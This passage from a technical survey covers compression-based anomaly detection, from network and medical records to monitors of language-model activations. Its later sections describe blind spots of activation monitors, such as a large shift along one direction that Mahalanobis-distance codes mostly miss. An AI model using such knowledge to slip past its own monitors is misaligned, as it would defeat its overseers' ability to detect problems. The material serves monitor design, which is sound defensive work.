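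The total number of added symbols worked less well on system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. For the screen-locking program xlock, two attack sequences added 183 and 176 symbols, but one long normal sequence added 776. Dividing by length corrected the ranking, with the attacks scoring 0.37 and 0.38 symbols per entry and normal sequences at most 0.11. Training was also slow, taking more than four hours on 9.2 million system calls from another program. Wang and colleagues report the highest-scoring sequences rather than setting a threshold, so these results don't give a false-positive rate either.

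### Reading probabilities from a Lempel–Ziv tree

*Anomaly Detection for Individual Sequences with Applications in Identifying Malicious Tools* (Siboni and Cohen, 2020) computes code lengths from probabilities instead of measuring file sizes. It uses the Lempel–Ziv algorithm LZ78, which cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string not yet stored. For example, it cuts aabdbbacbbda into a, ab, d, b, ba, c, bb and da. The phrases form a tree, and counts on its branches give the probability of each next symbol. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of a new string, and the negative logarithm of that product gives a code length without headers or rounding. In this example, the string bdca has a probability of 1/784 and a code length of 9.6 bits, while baba has a code length of 6.8 bits.

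The main test used about three hours of web traffic from a security company, with 19,164 normal flows and 65 hostile ones. A flow is the series of exchanges between one client and one server, and the hostile flows came from machines that an attacker controlled remotely. The detector used only the time gaps between exchanges, rounded to a few levels, so it can be used on encrypted traffic.

When the detector used a single short sequence from each flow, it had to flag 11.75% of normal flows to catch every hostile one. A majority vote over several sequences of ten gaps reduced this to 2.3% but required a longer wait. Hostile flows are so rare that even at 2.3%, only about one flag in eight would be correct. Siboni and Cohen used the labels to find the threshold that caught every hostile flow. A rule based only on the mean and spread of the training scores gave about 5% false alarms.

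A little hostile traffic in the training data did no significant harm. The choice of normal data mattered much more in a test on data theft from a web server. *Universal Anomaly Detection* (Siboni and Cohen, 2015), an earlier version of the work, also reports this test. The score was the distance between the phrase statistics of the test period and those of the training period. A script that copied large files off the server scored 19.05, against 0.91 for ordinary traffic. After Siboni and Cohen added 1.3 megabytes of harmless downloads to the normal data, the script scored 0.79 and ordinary traffic 0.84, so the detector could no longer identify the theft.

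In about 200 days of public data on New York taxi passengers, the same approach found all five known unusual days, including Thanksgiving and the day of a blizzard, with four false alarms. A stricter threshold found four of the five with no false alarms, and a looser one found all five with eight. A detector from the company Numenta, based on a type of recurrent neural network, had found all five with only two false alarms.

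### Problems with encoding

Byte compressors such as gzip match characters, so they cannot detect that two numbers are close. Theputatively similar values 0.4999 and 0.5000, for example, share little more than a zero and a decimal point. Keogh and colleagues describe three heart recordings, two of them from patients with the same condition. One of those two and the unrelated third were measured to eight digits and padded with zeros to sixteen. The padding compresses very well, so a compression-based similarity measure can pair these two recordings because of their format. Long tags in XML files cause the same problem.

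The remedy in that paper is to convert each series into a small alphabet of letters that stand for high, medium and low values, so that every letter carries a similar amount of information about the series' shape. But an alphabet that is too small discards differences that the detector needs. *A Pattern Dictionary Method for Anomaly Detection* (Sabeti, Oh and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of alphabet size on 200 artificial series, each with an anomalous stretch of 500 points, using windows of 100 points. The table gives the AUROC of three scores at different alphabet sizes. The normal code here is a dictionary of patterns from the training data, and the universal code is LZ78.

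| Levels used to encode the series | CDM | Normal code length | Normal minus universal code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.930 | 0.948 |
| 45 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| 90 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.963 |

With 90 levels, the three scores perform almost equally well, but with ten, the dissimilarity measure performs much worse than the other two. One likely reason is that 100 symbols from a ten-letter alphabet contain little information, so the compressor's overhead and rounding make up more of the file size. The compressor also has to suit the data. For DNA, Keogh and colleagues had to use one designed for its four-letter alphabet.

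The dissimilarity measure has another weakness that better encoding would not fix. If the normal data are fair coin tosses, they don't help compress anything else, so an ideal compressor gives a ratio of about 1 both for new coin tosses and for a string of ones. Høst-Madsen and colleagues argue that similarity measures of this type detect anomalies only because real compressors approximate Kolmogorov complexity poorly.

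### Comparing two codes along a stream

Atypicality, which compares a normal code with a universal one, avoids this weakness and can also detect a change of source in a stream. For example, if the proportion of ones changes from one third to two thirds, the normal code's average length rises from 0.918 to 1.252 bits per symbol, while a code built for the new source would average 0.918. A universal coder that starts at the change uses about four extra bits to learn the new proportion, so its output is 20 bits shorter than the normal code's after just over 70 symbols.

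A universal coder that started long before the change has adapted to the old source and must readjust before it can compress the new data well. The detector therefore searches for the subsequence on which a fresh universal coder saves the most bits. For each starting position, Sabeti and colleagues try different lengths and raise an alarm if the largest saving, after subtracting the bits needed to encode the length, exceeds a threshold τ. This search can require a lot of computation, since a stream of a million symbols has about 500 billion subsequences. Siboni and Cohen give this as a reason to score short, fixed-length sequences instead.

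Sabeti and colleagues applied the method to heart rate and skin temperature data from wristbands worn by two volunteers exposed to a cold virus. They used three days of recordings from before the exposure as the normal baseline. One volunteer became clearly infected, and the method flagged patterns only while that person was shedding virus. It flagged nothing for the other volunteer, who had a mild infection. Two people are too few to estimate the method's error rate.

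Høst-Madsen and colleagues searched for whale calls in underwater recordings off Hawaii, where wind, rain and waves kept changing the background noise. Instead of using a fixed code for normal sound, they refitted the code to every five minutes of sound, including any whale calls in it. This is acceptable if the calls are known to be short and rare, but the researchers warn against doing it on data in general.

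### How often a large saving occurs by chance

A stream monitor can check for a saving after every symbol, which gives it many chances for a false alarm. The 2^(−k) bound on randomness deficiency applies to a single string, but a similar bound covers all these checks at once. If P is the true normal source, the probability that a second code fixed in advance ever encodes the stream so far in at least k fewer bits than P's code is at most 2^(−k).

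To see why, let Q be the distribution that corresponds to the second code, and suppose the monitor stops at the first saving of at least k bits. Consider all the strings s at which it could stop. For each of them, −log₂ P(s) + log₂ Q(s) ≥ k, so P(s) ≤ 2^(−k) · Q(s). None of these strings is the beginning of another, because the monitor stops at the first alarm. They are therefore mutually exclusive outcomes, and their probabilities under Q add up to at most 1. Summing over them gives

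Pr(the monitor ever stops) = Σ P(s) ≤ 2^(−k) · Σ Q(s) ≤ 2^(−k).

For k = 20 the bound is still just under one in a million, however long the stream is. The second code can adapt as it reads the stream, provided it predicts each symbol only from earlier ones. The bound also holds for a file compressor if the file size includes all the overhead and a decoder can tell where each file ends.

This bound applies to a single starting position. A subsequence search starts again at every position, so a 20-bit threshold could produce about one false alarm on average over a million positions. Raising the threshold to 40 bits brings the chance of any false alarm back below one in a million.

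The guarantee holds only if P is correct. Suppose an operator estimates from 900 symbols that 10% are ones, when the true figure is 11%, a typical error for a sample that small. The normal code then uses about 0.0008 more bits per symbol than necessary, while a universal coder gradually learns the true proportion and avoids the excess. After about 37,000 symbols, the universal coder's output is 20 bits shorter on average, and the monitor raises an alarm although nothing has changed. Any persistent error in P that the second code can learn will cause a false alarm on a long enough stream.

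### Models that follow the stream

One response is to keep updating P. Kenji Yamanishi and colleagues built SmartSifter in 2000 for streams whose normal behaviour drifts. It models categories, such as the type of network service, with a table of frequencies, and numbers with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. SmartSifter scores each new record before updating the model with it. The score can be the record's code length under the model learned so far. Each update also reduces the weight of older records. If the reduction is 1%, a record loses half its influence after 69 more have arrived. Faster forgetting reduces false alarms from drift, but makes the model more likely to learn a gradual attack as normal.

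SmartSifter scores single records, and a long code could mean either an isolated oddity or the start of a lasting change. The MDL change statistic, which Yamanishi and Kohei Miyaguchi applied to gradual changes in 2016, tests for the latter. It takes a stretch of the stream and asks whether one model for the whole stretch needs more bits than separate models for the parts before and after a possible change point:

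saving = L(whole stretch) − L(before) − L(after).

Each length includes a penalty for fitting the model to the data, so splitting the stretch does not always shorten the total. Suppose 100 symbols contain 10 ones and the next 100 contain 30. Encoding the data takes 144.4 bits with one model and 135.0 with two. The second model adds a penalty of about 3 bits, so splitting still saves about 6 bits, which favours a change. The statistic needs no fixed model of normal data, but it does not show which side of the change is abnormal, and it raises no alarm on a stream that is abnormal throughout.

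*CyberCScope* (Nakamura, Kawabata et al., 2025) is a detector that uses MDL to keep a library of traffic patterns. It divides network events into windows of 30 seconds or four minutes and describes each window as a mixture of 48 typical kinds of event. Each kind has its own distribution over destination ports and over quantities such as connection time, which have many small values and a few very large ones. For each window, the detector keeps the current pattern, switches to another stored one or adds a new one, whichever needs the fewest bits in total. Stored patterns don't need to be described again, so it adds a new one only when that saves more bits on the data than the new description takes.

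The anomaly score is the window's code length under the pattern that has covered the most time so far. Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of up to 18 million events, including attacks such as password guessing and attempts to overload servers. It separated attacks from normal traffic better than two other stream detectors, and several of the patterns it added coincided with particular kinds of attack. It processed most four-minute windows in under four minutes, fast enough to keep up with the stream. But the score adds up the bits for every event in a window, so a harmless surge in traffic raises it too. An attack that lasted long enough would also become the most common pattern, and the method would then score other windows against it.

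## Codes learned from normal records

Byte compressors rely on repeated strings, which suits logs but not records such as shopping baskets, where item order carries no information. For such records, data miners build a code from combinations of items that often occur together. A record gets a short code if it is made up of these combinations and a long one if its items must be coded separately. The code also shows which parts of a record took the most bits.

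### The Krimp code table

*KRIMP* (Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes, 2011) describes an algorithm that learns a code table. The table lists patterns, which are sets of items, and gives each pattern a code. Each individual item also has an entry. To encode a record, Krimp goes through the patterns from longest to shortest and picks the first one whose items all appear in the record. It then removes those items and repeats the search on what remains. The chosen patterns, which never overlap, form the record's cover.

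The usage of a pattern X is the number of records whose cover includes it. More heavily used patterns get shorter codes:

L(X) = −log₂(usage(X) / total usage of all patterns).

The candidates are all sets of items that appear together in at least a chosen number of records. These can outnumber the records by many orders of magnitude, so Krimp must select among them. It tries the most common candidates first, and the longest first among equally common ones. It keeps a candidate only if adding it reduces the two-part MDL score, which is the combined length of the table and the encoded data. After each addition, it removes any older pattern that no longer saves bits. The table's length includes, for each pattern in use, its code and the bits needed to list its items using codes for single items.

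Suppose a computer records which of five actions each program performs, and 18 ordinary programs produce these records:

| Actions | Number of records |
|---|---|
| open, read, close | 8 |
| open, read, close, send | 5 |
| open, read, close, delete | 2 |
| send | 2 |
| open, delete | 1 |

With codes for single actions only, the data take 119.6 bits and the table takes 25.7, for a total of 145.3. Krimp's first candidate is the pattern "open, read, close", which occurs in 15 records. Adding it cuts the data to 39.2 bits and the table to 25.1, so the total falls to 64.3. The longer pattern "open, read, close, send" occurs in five records. Krimp rejects it because adding it would raise the total to 77.6. No other candidate lowers the total either.

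"Read" and "close" never occur outside the pattern in these records, so their own entries have zero usage and infinite code lengths. Adding one to every count avoids this problem:

| Pattern | Usage | Usage plus one | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, read, close | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| send | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| delete | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| open | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| read | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| close | 0 | 1 | 5 |

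The record of a new program that opens, reads, closes and sends takes 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The record of one that reads, closes, sends and deletes also contains four actions, but it takes 5 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 15 bits. Most of the difference comes from the missing "open". With it, the pattern would apply and the record would take only 6 bits.

### A one-class detector

Smets and Vreeken (2011), in *The Odd One Out*, turn Krimp into a one-class detector called OC3. They fit a code table to normal records and flag any new record whose code is longer than a threshold. To set the threshold, they use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

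Pr(code length ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

The value of k is 3 for a false-positive rate of at most 10%, and almost 10 for a rate of at most 1%. The threshold can therefore be higher than any code length in the training data. The bound is cautious, since a threshold of three standard deviations flagged only 0.2% of normal stories in the misspelling experiment by Suresh and colleagues, far below the 10% limit. An operator who relies on it may miss anomalies that a lower threshold would catch. The guarantee also depends on the true mean and standard deviation, which the operator has to estimate.

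A few known anomalies can help set the threshold. Smets and Vreeken create artificial anomalies by swapping items in the known ones, favouring swaps that keep the code short so that detection does not look too easy. On one class of handwritten digits, the initial threshold flagged 5% of normal records and missed 0.2% of anomalies. Four known anomalies were enough to find a more balanced threshold, which flagged 1.8% and missed 1.5%. The method assumes that future anomalies will resemble the known ones.

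Smets and Vreeken tested the detector on 13 data sets, treating each class in turn as normal and the others as anomalies. They compared it with a one-class support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method. The table gives AUROC figures for seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Krimp detector | Support vector method | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
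| Handwritten digits | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Chess, 28,056 positions | 0.949 | 0.865 | 0.804 |
| Connect-4 | 0.737 | 0.551 | 0.622 |
| Breast cancer | 0.871 | 0.965 | 0.728 |
| Chess, 3,196 positions | 0.686 | 0.656 | 0.823 |
| Diabetes | 0.509 | 0.653 | 0.506 |

Overall, the Krimp detector was about as good as the support vector method, and both beat nearest neighbours. Krimp did especially well on some of the larger data sets, which gave it more examples to learn patterns from. The diabetes data set has only 768 records, many of them identical except for their class, so no detector could separate the classes well.

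The detector was also effective at screening newborn babies for MCADD, a rare metabolic disease that can be fatal if undiagnosed. The data, from Antwerp University Hospital, covered 32,916 healthy babies and eight with the disease. All eight were among the 15 babies whose records had the longest codes. Flagging those 15 would catch every case with only seven false alarms, although eight cases are too few to estimate reliably how many a screening programme would miss. The seven healthy babies were still statistical anomalies, because they had rare combinations of blood values.

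### Explaining a flag

A doctor may be reluctant to act on a score without a reason for it. Krimp's cover provides one, because an anomalous record is typically covered by many single items with long codes. Reviewers can also look for common patterns that are missing from the record. A code table usually has at most a few hundred entries, few enough to check by hand. For the babies with MCADD, the covers grouped particular values of the same blood measurements that specialists use for diagnosis.

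Smets and Vreeken also look for small changes to a record that would shorten its code. They altered one value in a healthy baby's record, which broke up a large pattern and made the record look anomalous. Searching for the best single correction recovered the original value. For a baby flagged as a true anomaly, no single correction shortened the code much. The test can help a reviewer distinguish a recording error from a record that is unusual in many ways. But the correction that shortens the code most isn't necessarily the true one. In the five-action example, adding "open" makes the odd program look more normal but doesn't prove that the log omitted an action.

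### Several tables instead of one

CompreX, which Leman Akoglu and colleagues introduced in 2012, uses several code tables for data arranged in columns, such as a customer's country, payment method and type of purchase. It begins with a separate table for each column. According to the patent *Anomaly, Association and Clustering Detection* (Akoglu and Tong, 2016), the algorithm then looks for groups of columns that carry information about each other, tries merging the tables for the most promising pair first, and keeps the merged table only if the total code length falls.

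A record's score is the sum of its code lengths in all the tables. If payment method depends on country but purchase type depends on neither, CompreX can put payment method and country in one table and purchase type in another. A single table would also need patterns that combine all three, even though those combinations add no information. Separate tables also show which group of columns made a record's code long.

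In the patent's version for incoming data, the detector flags a record whose score is more than three standard deviations above the mean. It adds all unflagged records to the usage counts, so, like SmartSifter, it adapts to gradual changes but can also come to treat a repeated anomaly as normal.

*Categorical anomaly detection in heterogeneous data using minimum description length clustering* (Cheney, Berrada and colleagues, 2020) compared CompreX with Krimp and two simpler codes on 14 data sets, using two measures of ranking quality. CompreX had the best score, or tied for it, in 13 of the 28 comparisons, more than any other method. On one set of records from Android devices under attack, its AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.884 for Krimp. But Krimp did better on some other data sets, so splitting the columns does not always help.

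### Common patterns that rarely occur together

A record can be anomalous even if every part of it has a short code. *Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) gives the example of a population in which half the people drink Coke and half drink Pepsi, but almost nobody drinks both. Each drink has a short code because it is common. Krimp adds the two code lengths as if the choices were independent, so a person who drinks both does not stand out.

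Bertens and colleagues instead score each record by its most surprising pair of patterns:

score = max log₂(P(X)P(Y) / P(XY)).

P(X) and P(Y) are the shares of records that contain each pattern, and P(XY) is the share that contains both. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 people drink Coke, 5,000 drink Pepsi and one person drinks both. If the choices were independent, about 2,500 people would drink both, so the one person who does gets a score of log₂ 2,500 ≈ 11.3 bits, and an analyst can see from the pair of drinks why that person was flagged.

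Checking every pair of frequent patterns would take too long on most data sets. Bertens and colleagues therefore check only pairs from a small set of patterns chosen by Krimp or by Slim, a faster algorithm of the same type. In artificial data sets, each with one planted pair, their method always ranked the record containing that pair first. In sets of 5,000 records, the Krimp detector ranked it between 2,420th and 2,757th on average, about what random ordering would give. CompreX did no better in a similar test on data arranged in columns. The test data were designed to contain the kind of anomaly that the new score is meant to detect. Bertens and colleagues present the score as an addition to code length, not a replacement.

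In a data set of 48,842 adults, the record with the highest score described a woman whose relationship status was "husband". The next three described men listed as "wife". The Krimp detector ranked these four records 115th, 148th, 89th and 4,090th, so three of them were fairly unusual by its measure too. Among 101 animals, the platypus scored highest; it is the only mammal in the data that lays eggs. In a collection of research abstracts, the highest score went to one that combined "pattern mining" with "training" in the sense of physical exercise.

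A new record can contain a pair of patterns that never occurred together in the training data. P(XY) is then zero and the score is infinite, even if both patterns are so rare that their never occurring together means little. A monitor would need a correction, such as adding a small amount to every count, and the choice of correction could affect which records it flags.

### Mixed populations

A single code learned from two populations can fail to flag records that belong to neither. Suppose a computer runs two equally common kinds of program and records which of ten possible actions each program performs. Programs of one kind perform each of the first five actions with probability 0.9 and each of the other five with probability 0.1. For programs of the other kind, the probabilities are reversed. Each action then has an overall probability of one half, so a code that treats actions as independent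 uses exactly 10 bits for every possible record and cannot rank any program as more unusual than another.

With a separate code for each kind of program, one bit identifies the code used, and an ordinary program takes about 5.7 bits to encode, including that bit. A program that performs all ten actions takes about 18.4 bits under either code, because five of its actions are unusual for the kind of program that code describes.

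Cheney and colleagues build such a mixture without knowing the populations in advance. Their algorithm assigns records to groups at random, fits a code to each group, and moves every record to the group whose code describes it most briefly. It repeats the last two steps until the total code length stops falling by much. It then tries larger numbers of groups and chooses the number with the smallest total, including the bits needed to describe all the codes and to say which group each record belongs to. A record's anomaly score is

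L(x) = min over i of [L(i) + L(x | Hᵢ)],

where L(i) is the number of bits needed to name group i, and Hᵢ is that group's code.

In an artificial test, Cheney and colleagues planted three anomalies whose statistics were the average of three large groups. A single code ranked them 35th, 1,315th and 1,655th. A mixture of codes shortened the encoded data by over 30% and ranked the anomalies 17th, 42nd and 109th.

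The team then used data from security exercises in which simulated intruders attacked computers running four operating systems. Each record listed which kinds of action a process had performed, such as reading a file or starting another process. The table gives the AUROCs for the two attack scenarios. The simple code treats each attribute as independent, and the mixture combines several simple codes.

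| Computer and scenario | Krimp | CompreX | Simple code | Mixture of simple codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, first | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| BSD, first | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.882 | 0.975 |
| Linux, first | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.821 | 0.887 |
| Android, first | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.826 | 0.860 |
| Windows, second | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.881 |
| BSD, second | 0.936 | 0.904 | 0.873 | 0.917 |
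| Linux, second | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| Android, second | 0.884 | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.907 |

Using a mixture improved the simple code's results in every row, though only slightly in the last, and brought them roughly level with those of Krimp and CompreX. Krimp and CompreX gained less from mixtures, perhaps because patterns already capture much of the difference between populations. In the example above, a pattern for the first five actions and another for the last five would describe the two kinds of program fairly well.

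Even the better scores could leave investigators with too many records to check. The first Linux data set has 247,160 records, of which about 0.01% belong to the attack. With an AUROC of 0.887, an average attack record has about 28,000 normal records ranked above it. Cheney and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives more weight to anomalies near the top of the list, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On this data set, the mixture scored 0.407, compared with 0.264 for the simple code, and outperformed both Krimp and CompreX.

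Better compression did not always improve detection. On a collection of network probes, a mixture compressed the data better than the simple code but had a lower AUROC (0.937 versus 0.951). Cheney and colleagues suggest that the anomalies may have been close to one large group but unlike the data as a whole. Alternatively, the mixture may have used one of its codes for the probes themselves, since they made up 6.4% of the records.

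### Graphs

Similar codes can describe graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, such as computers and the connections between them. In 2003, Caleb Noble and Diane Cook used a program called Subdue, which compresses a graph by repeatedly finding a small structure that recurs in it and replacing each copy with a single node. They gave high anomaly scores to parts of the graph that compressed little, or only after many repetitions.

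Other graph methods use blocks instead of recurring structures. Galbrun describes this as dividing data into regions, each with its own probability distribution. For a graph, a region can be all the possible edges between two groups of nodes. If two groups of 20 computers each have only one connection between them, the region contains one of 400 possible edges. Encoding the region takes about 10 bits, and would take almost none without that edge, so the connection stands out even if both computers are otherwise ordinary.

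### Training data, search cost and alternatives

Smets and Vreeken expect their detector to tolerate a few anomalies in its training records if normal records are a strong majority and differ greatly from the anomalies. Repeated anomalies are more dangerous because they can form patterns of their own. In the five-action example, ten copies of the record "read, close, send, delete" would be enough for Krimp to add it as a pattern, which would shorten the record's code from 15 bits to about 2.

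Finding a good code table can also take a long time, because the number of possible patterns doubles with every new item. Krimp limits its search by ignoring patterns below a minimum frequency, but this can leave out useful ones. On the smaller chess collection, Smets and Vreeken had to ignore patterns found in fewer than 400 positions, and they attribute the low score to missing patterns. In *Slim*, Smets and Vreeken developed a faster search that builds patterns directly, compresses better than Krimp, and can stop at any time with a usable table.

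CompreX can be much slower than other methods. In tests by Bertens and colleagues on 5,000 artificial records with 100 columns, CompreX took about an hour and a half, while their own method took 29 seconds. Cheney and colleagues also found CompreX slower than Krimp, although its inventors had reported the opposite. Differences in programming languages and software versions may explain some of the gap. For a monitor, most of this work happens before deployment, because scoring a new record only requires finding its cover. A slow search therefore matters most if the operator has to refit the code often.

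Detectors that do not use compression can be just as accurate, as the support vector results show, but they usually explain less. Newer methods often turn records into embeddings, vectors of numbers that a detector can compare by distance. *AnoMATE* (Sattarov, Baudisch and Steinbuß, 2026) uses embeddings for financial records that mix numbers and categories. Krimp can use numbers only after someone has divided them into ranges, so for the MCADD data Smets and Vreeken divided each of 21 measurements into at most ten. Ranges that are too wide lose detail, as small alphabets do for time series, while narrow ones leave fewer examples of each pattern.

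## How to measure the code length of an activation

Anyone who runs a language model has a program that generates its activations, whereas nobody has such a program for shopping baskets or web traffic. Given the weights and the prompt, the activations need almost no extra bits. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so encoding one token takes 17 bits and a 500-token prompt takes about 8,500. At one layer, such a prompt produces about two million numbers, which take 33 million bits at 16 bits each. A receiver who already has the weights could rebuild these activations from the 8,500-bit prompt and an instruction to run the model up to that layer.

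This description is just as short for a jailbreak or gibberish as for an ordinary question of the same length. A better code for text would give likely prompts fewer bits than unlikely ones, but it would only measure how surprising the text is, which the model's next-token probabilities already show.

An activation can compress poorly only relative to a restricted coder. The coders used for monitoring receive the activation without the prompt, so they can't rerun the network to reproduce it. Instead, they describe it with a fairly simple model fitted to normal activations, which relies on regularities such as typical values, correlations and recurring directions. An activation gets a long code if it lacks the regularities that the chosen coder uses.

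### Rounding real numbers

A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a coder has to round. If it rounds each of d coordinates to a multiple of Δ, the rounded activation has a probability of about p(x) · Δ^d, where p is the density of normal activations. The code length is

L(x) = −log₂ p(x) − d log₂ Δ.

For 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, rounding to the nearest 1/16 gives an average code length of about 24,800 bits, and rounding to the nearest 1/256 gives about 41,200. Halving the rounding step Δ adds one bit per coordinate to every activation's code length, so it does not change which activations look anomalous.

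Precision matters more when a coder sends an approximation first and a correction second, because extra digits lengthen the approximation and may shorten the correction. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) reduce the precision until the loss exceeds a set tolerance. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, about 5 bits per number were enough. Rounding changed the squared error by about 0.0001, against a tolerance of 0.0150.

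Rounding can also cause false alarms. If normal activations hardly vary in some direction, a rounding error there may be many standard deviations large and add dozens of bits to the code length. A common precaution is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction.

### Mahalanobis distance as a code length

The simplest coder for activations fits a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Its density is

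p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−D²/2), where D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

D is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean of normal data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Taking the negative logarithm gives

L(x) = D² / (2 ln 2) + ½ log₂((2π)^d · |Σ|) − d log₂ Δ.

Only the first term of the Gaussian code length depends on x, so ranking activations by code length is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance. Each unit of squared distance adds 0.72 bits.

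Fitting the Gaussian takes a lot of data. For 4,096 coordinates, Σ contains about 8.4 million separate variances and covariances. With fewer than 4,096 examples, some directions have an estimated variance of zero, and the formula is undefined unless the operator adds the small constant described above.

### A large shift in one of 4,096 directions

Whitening transforms activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. For Gaussian activations with 4,096 whitened coordinates, D² is the sum of 4,096 squared standard normal variables, so its mean is 4,096 and its standard deviation is √8,192, or about 90.5. The part of the code length that depends on distance therefore averages about 2,955 bits, with a standard deviation of about 65 bits.

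Suppose something pushes an activation ten standard deviations along one direction. A monitor that measured only that direction would almost never miss the shift. But the push adds an average of 100 to D², which lengthens the code by 72 bits, or 1.1 standard deviations of the total code length. The activation's typical distance from the mean rises from 64 to 64.8. Using total code length to detect the shift gives an AUROC of about 0.78, and a threshold that flags 1% of normal activations catches only about 12% of the shifted ones.

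Increasing every deviation from the mean by 5% has a much larger effect. It adds about 303 bits, or 4.6 standard deviations, although no single coordinate looks unusual. Mahalanobis distance therefore works well for anomalies that affect many directions at once, but it can miss a new concept that the model represents along one direction.

Comparing the Gaussian code with one that can specify individual directions recovers most of the lost signal. The second code could specify one unusual coordinate and the size of its shift, then encode the activation as normal apart from that shift. Specifying one of 4,096 coordinates takes 12 bits, and giving the shift to the nearest standard deviation takes 6 bits if the allowed range has 64 values. Accounting for the shift saves about 72 bits, so the net saving after these 18 bits is about 54. By the bound for comparing two codes, an activation drawn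 from the Gaussian would save that much with probability at most 2^(−54). Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so the true false-alarm rate could be far higher.

### Residuals from a smaller description

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which normal data vary most. A coder can keep the first few hundred directions, describe each activation by its position along them, and use the squared length of the remainder, called the reconstruction error, as the score. If the remainder behaves like Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every discarded direction, a reconstruction error of e corresponds to a code length of e / (2σ² ln 2) bits, plus a constant.

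The error alone leaves out the bits needed to describe the activation's position along the kept directions. An activation ten standard deviations from the mean along one of them has no extra error, although a full Gaussian code would add 72 bits for it. The error also treats all discarded directions alike, so a small but very unusual deviation in a direction that hardly ever varies adds little. A complete code would count both the position and the error, with a separate variance for each direction.

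An autoencoder replaces the flat subspace with a curved one. It is a neural network that squeezes its input through a small middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. Its reconstruction error has the same limitation, since the network can rebuild an unfamiliar activation well even when the code for the middle layer might be long.

*Anomaly Detection based on Compressed Data* (Marchioni, Enttsel and colleagues, 2021) analyses what a detector loses when it receives only the compressed version of a signal. The analysis was written with industrial sensors in mind but covers any Gaussian signal. For a tolerance θ, the most efficient lossy code sets every component with a variance below θ to zero, which removes any anomaly confined to those components. It uses ½ log₂(λ/θ) bits for each component with a larger variance λ.

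Anomalies can become undetectable even before the code zeroes any component. For example, a normal signal might have two components with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, and an anomaly might have the same total energy but a variance of 1 in each. Without compression, the anomaly's code is 0.81 bits longer on average. At θ = 0.32, the anomaly takes 0.22 bits more than normal data on the weak component and 0.22 fewer on the strong one, so the average code lengths are equal. With more compression, anomalies get shorter codes than normal signals.

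Marchioni and colleagues prove that such a critical level always exists for an anomaly whose energy is spread evenly, and that most randomly chosen anomalies are close to evenly spread when there are many dimensions. In simulations with 32 components, a detector based on code length and a one-class support vector machine both failed near the predicted level. Detectors that knew the anomaly's statistics failed completely only at the maximum distortion. Compression by principal components or an autoencoder gave similar results.

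An activation monitor has an advantage over these detectors if it uses both the compressed description and the error, which it can measure because it still has the original activation.

### Flows and diffusion models

An activation coder can also be a normalising flow, an invertible network like the image model Glow. If f is its map from normal data to standard Gaussian noise and J(x) the matrix of derivatives, the code length is

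L(x) = −log₂ N(f(x)) − log₂ |det J(x)| − d log₂ Δ,

where N is the standard Gaussian density. Whitening is the simplest flow. Its map is linear, so the determinant is the same everywhere and the ranking is again by Mahalanobis distance. A nonlinear flow can represent clusters and curved shapes that a single Gaussian cannot. But every step must be invertible, which limits the network's design, and a flow can still give unfamiliar inputs short codes, as Glow did with house numbers.

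A diffusion model does not need invertible layers. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) train one in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* by mixing each activation with random noise in varying proportions and training a network to predict the direction from the activation to the noise.

The diffusion models were trained on one billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama models, which have about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The diffusion models had between 0.5 and 3.4 billion parameters, so the largest was bigger than the smaller Llama model. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single A100 graphics processor. Training loss fell steadily with more computation, and each 60-fold increase in computation halved the gap between the loss and its estimated minimum.

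The table compares the largest diffusion model for each Llama model with a sparse autoencoder. Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. The last two rows show the increase in the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its real activations. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Best possible | Sparse autoencoder | Diffusion model |
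|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 1B model | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.53 |
| Fréchet distance, 8B model | 2.60 | 6.91 | 5.93 |
| Added loss, 8B base model | 0 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Added loss, 8B chat model | 0 | 0.222 | 0.086 |

The Fréchet results are impressive because the diffusion model started from pure noise, while the sparse autoencoder rebuilt real activations. However, they are weak evidence that the diffusion model is a better coder than a single Gaussian. A Gaussian fitted to the activations has the right mean and covariance, so it would come close to the best possible Fréchet distance. The added loss is better evidence that the diffusion model has learned finer structure, although in that test it started from a half-noised copy of the real activation.

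Luo and colleagues used their diffusion models to steer language models and find interpretable features. They suggest anomaly detection only as future work, since a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations. Averaging the loss over noise levels with suitable weights turns it into an upper bound on the code length, but this requires running a large network several times for each token. Better generation also does not guarantee better detection. For example, the diffusion model tested on ImageNet-200 activations scored barely above guessing. The models of Luo and colleagues also treat each token separately, so they can't detect an unusual sequence of individually ordinary activations.

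### A sparse autoencoder as a message

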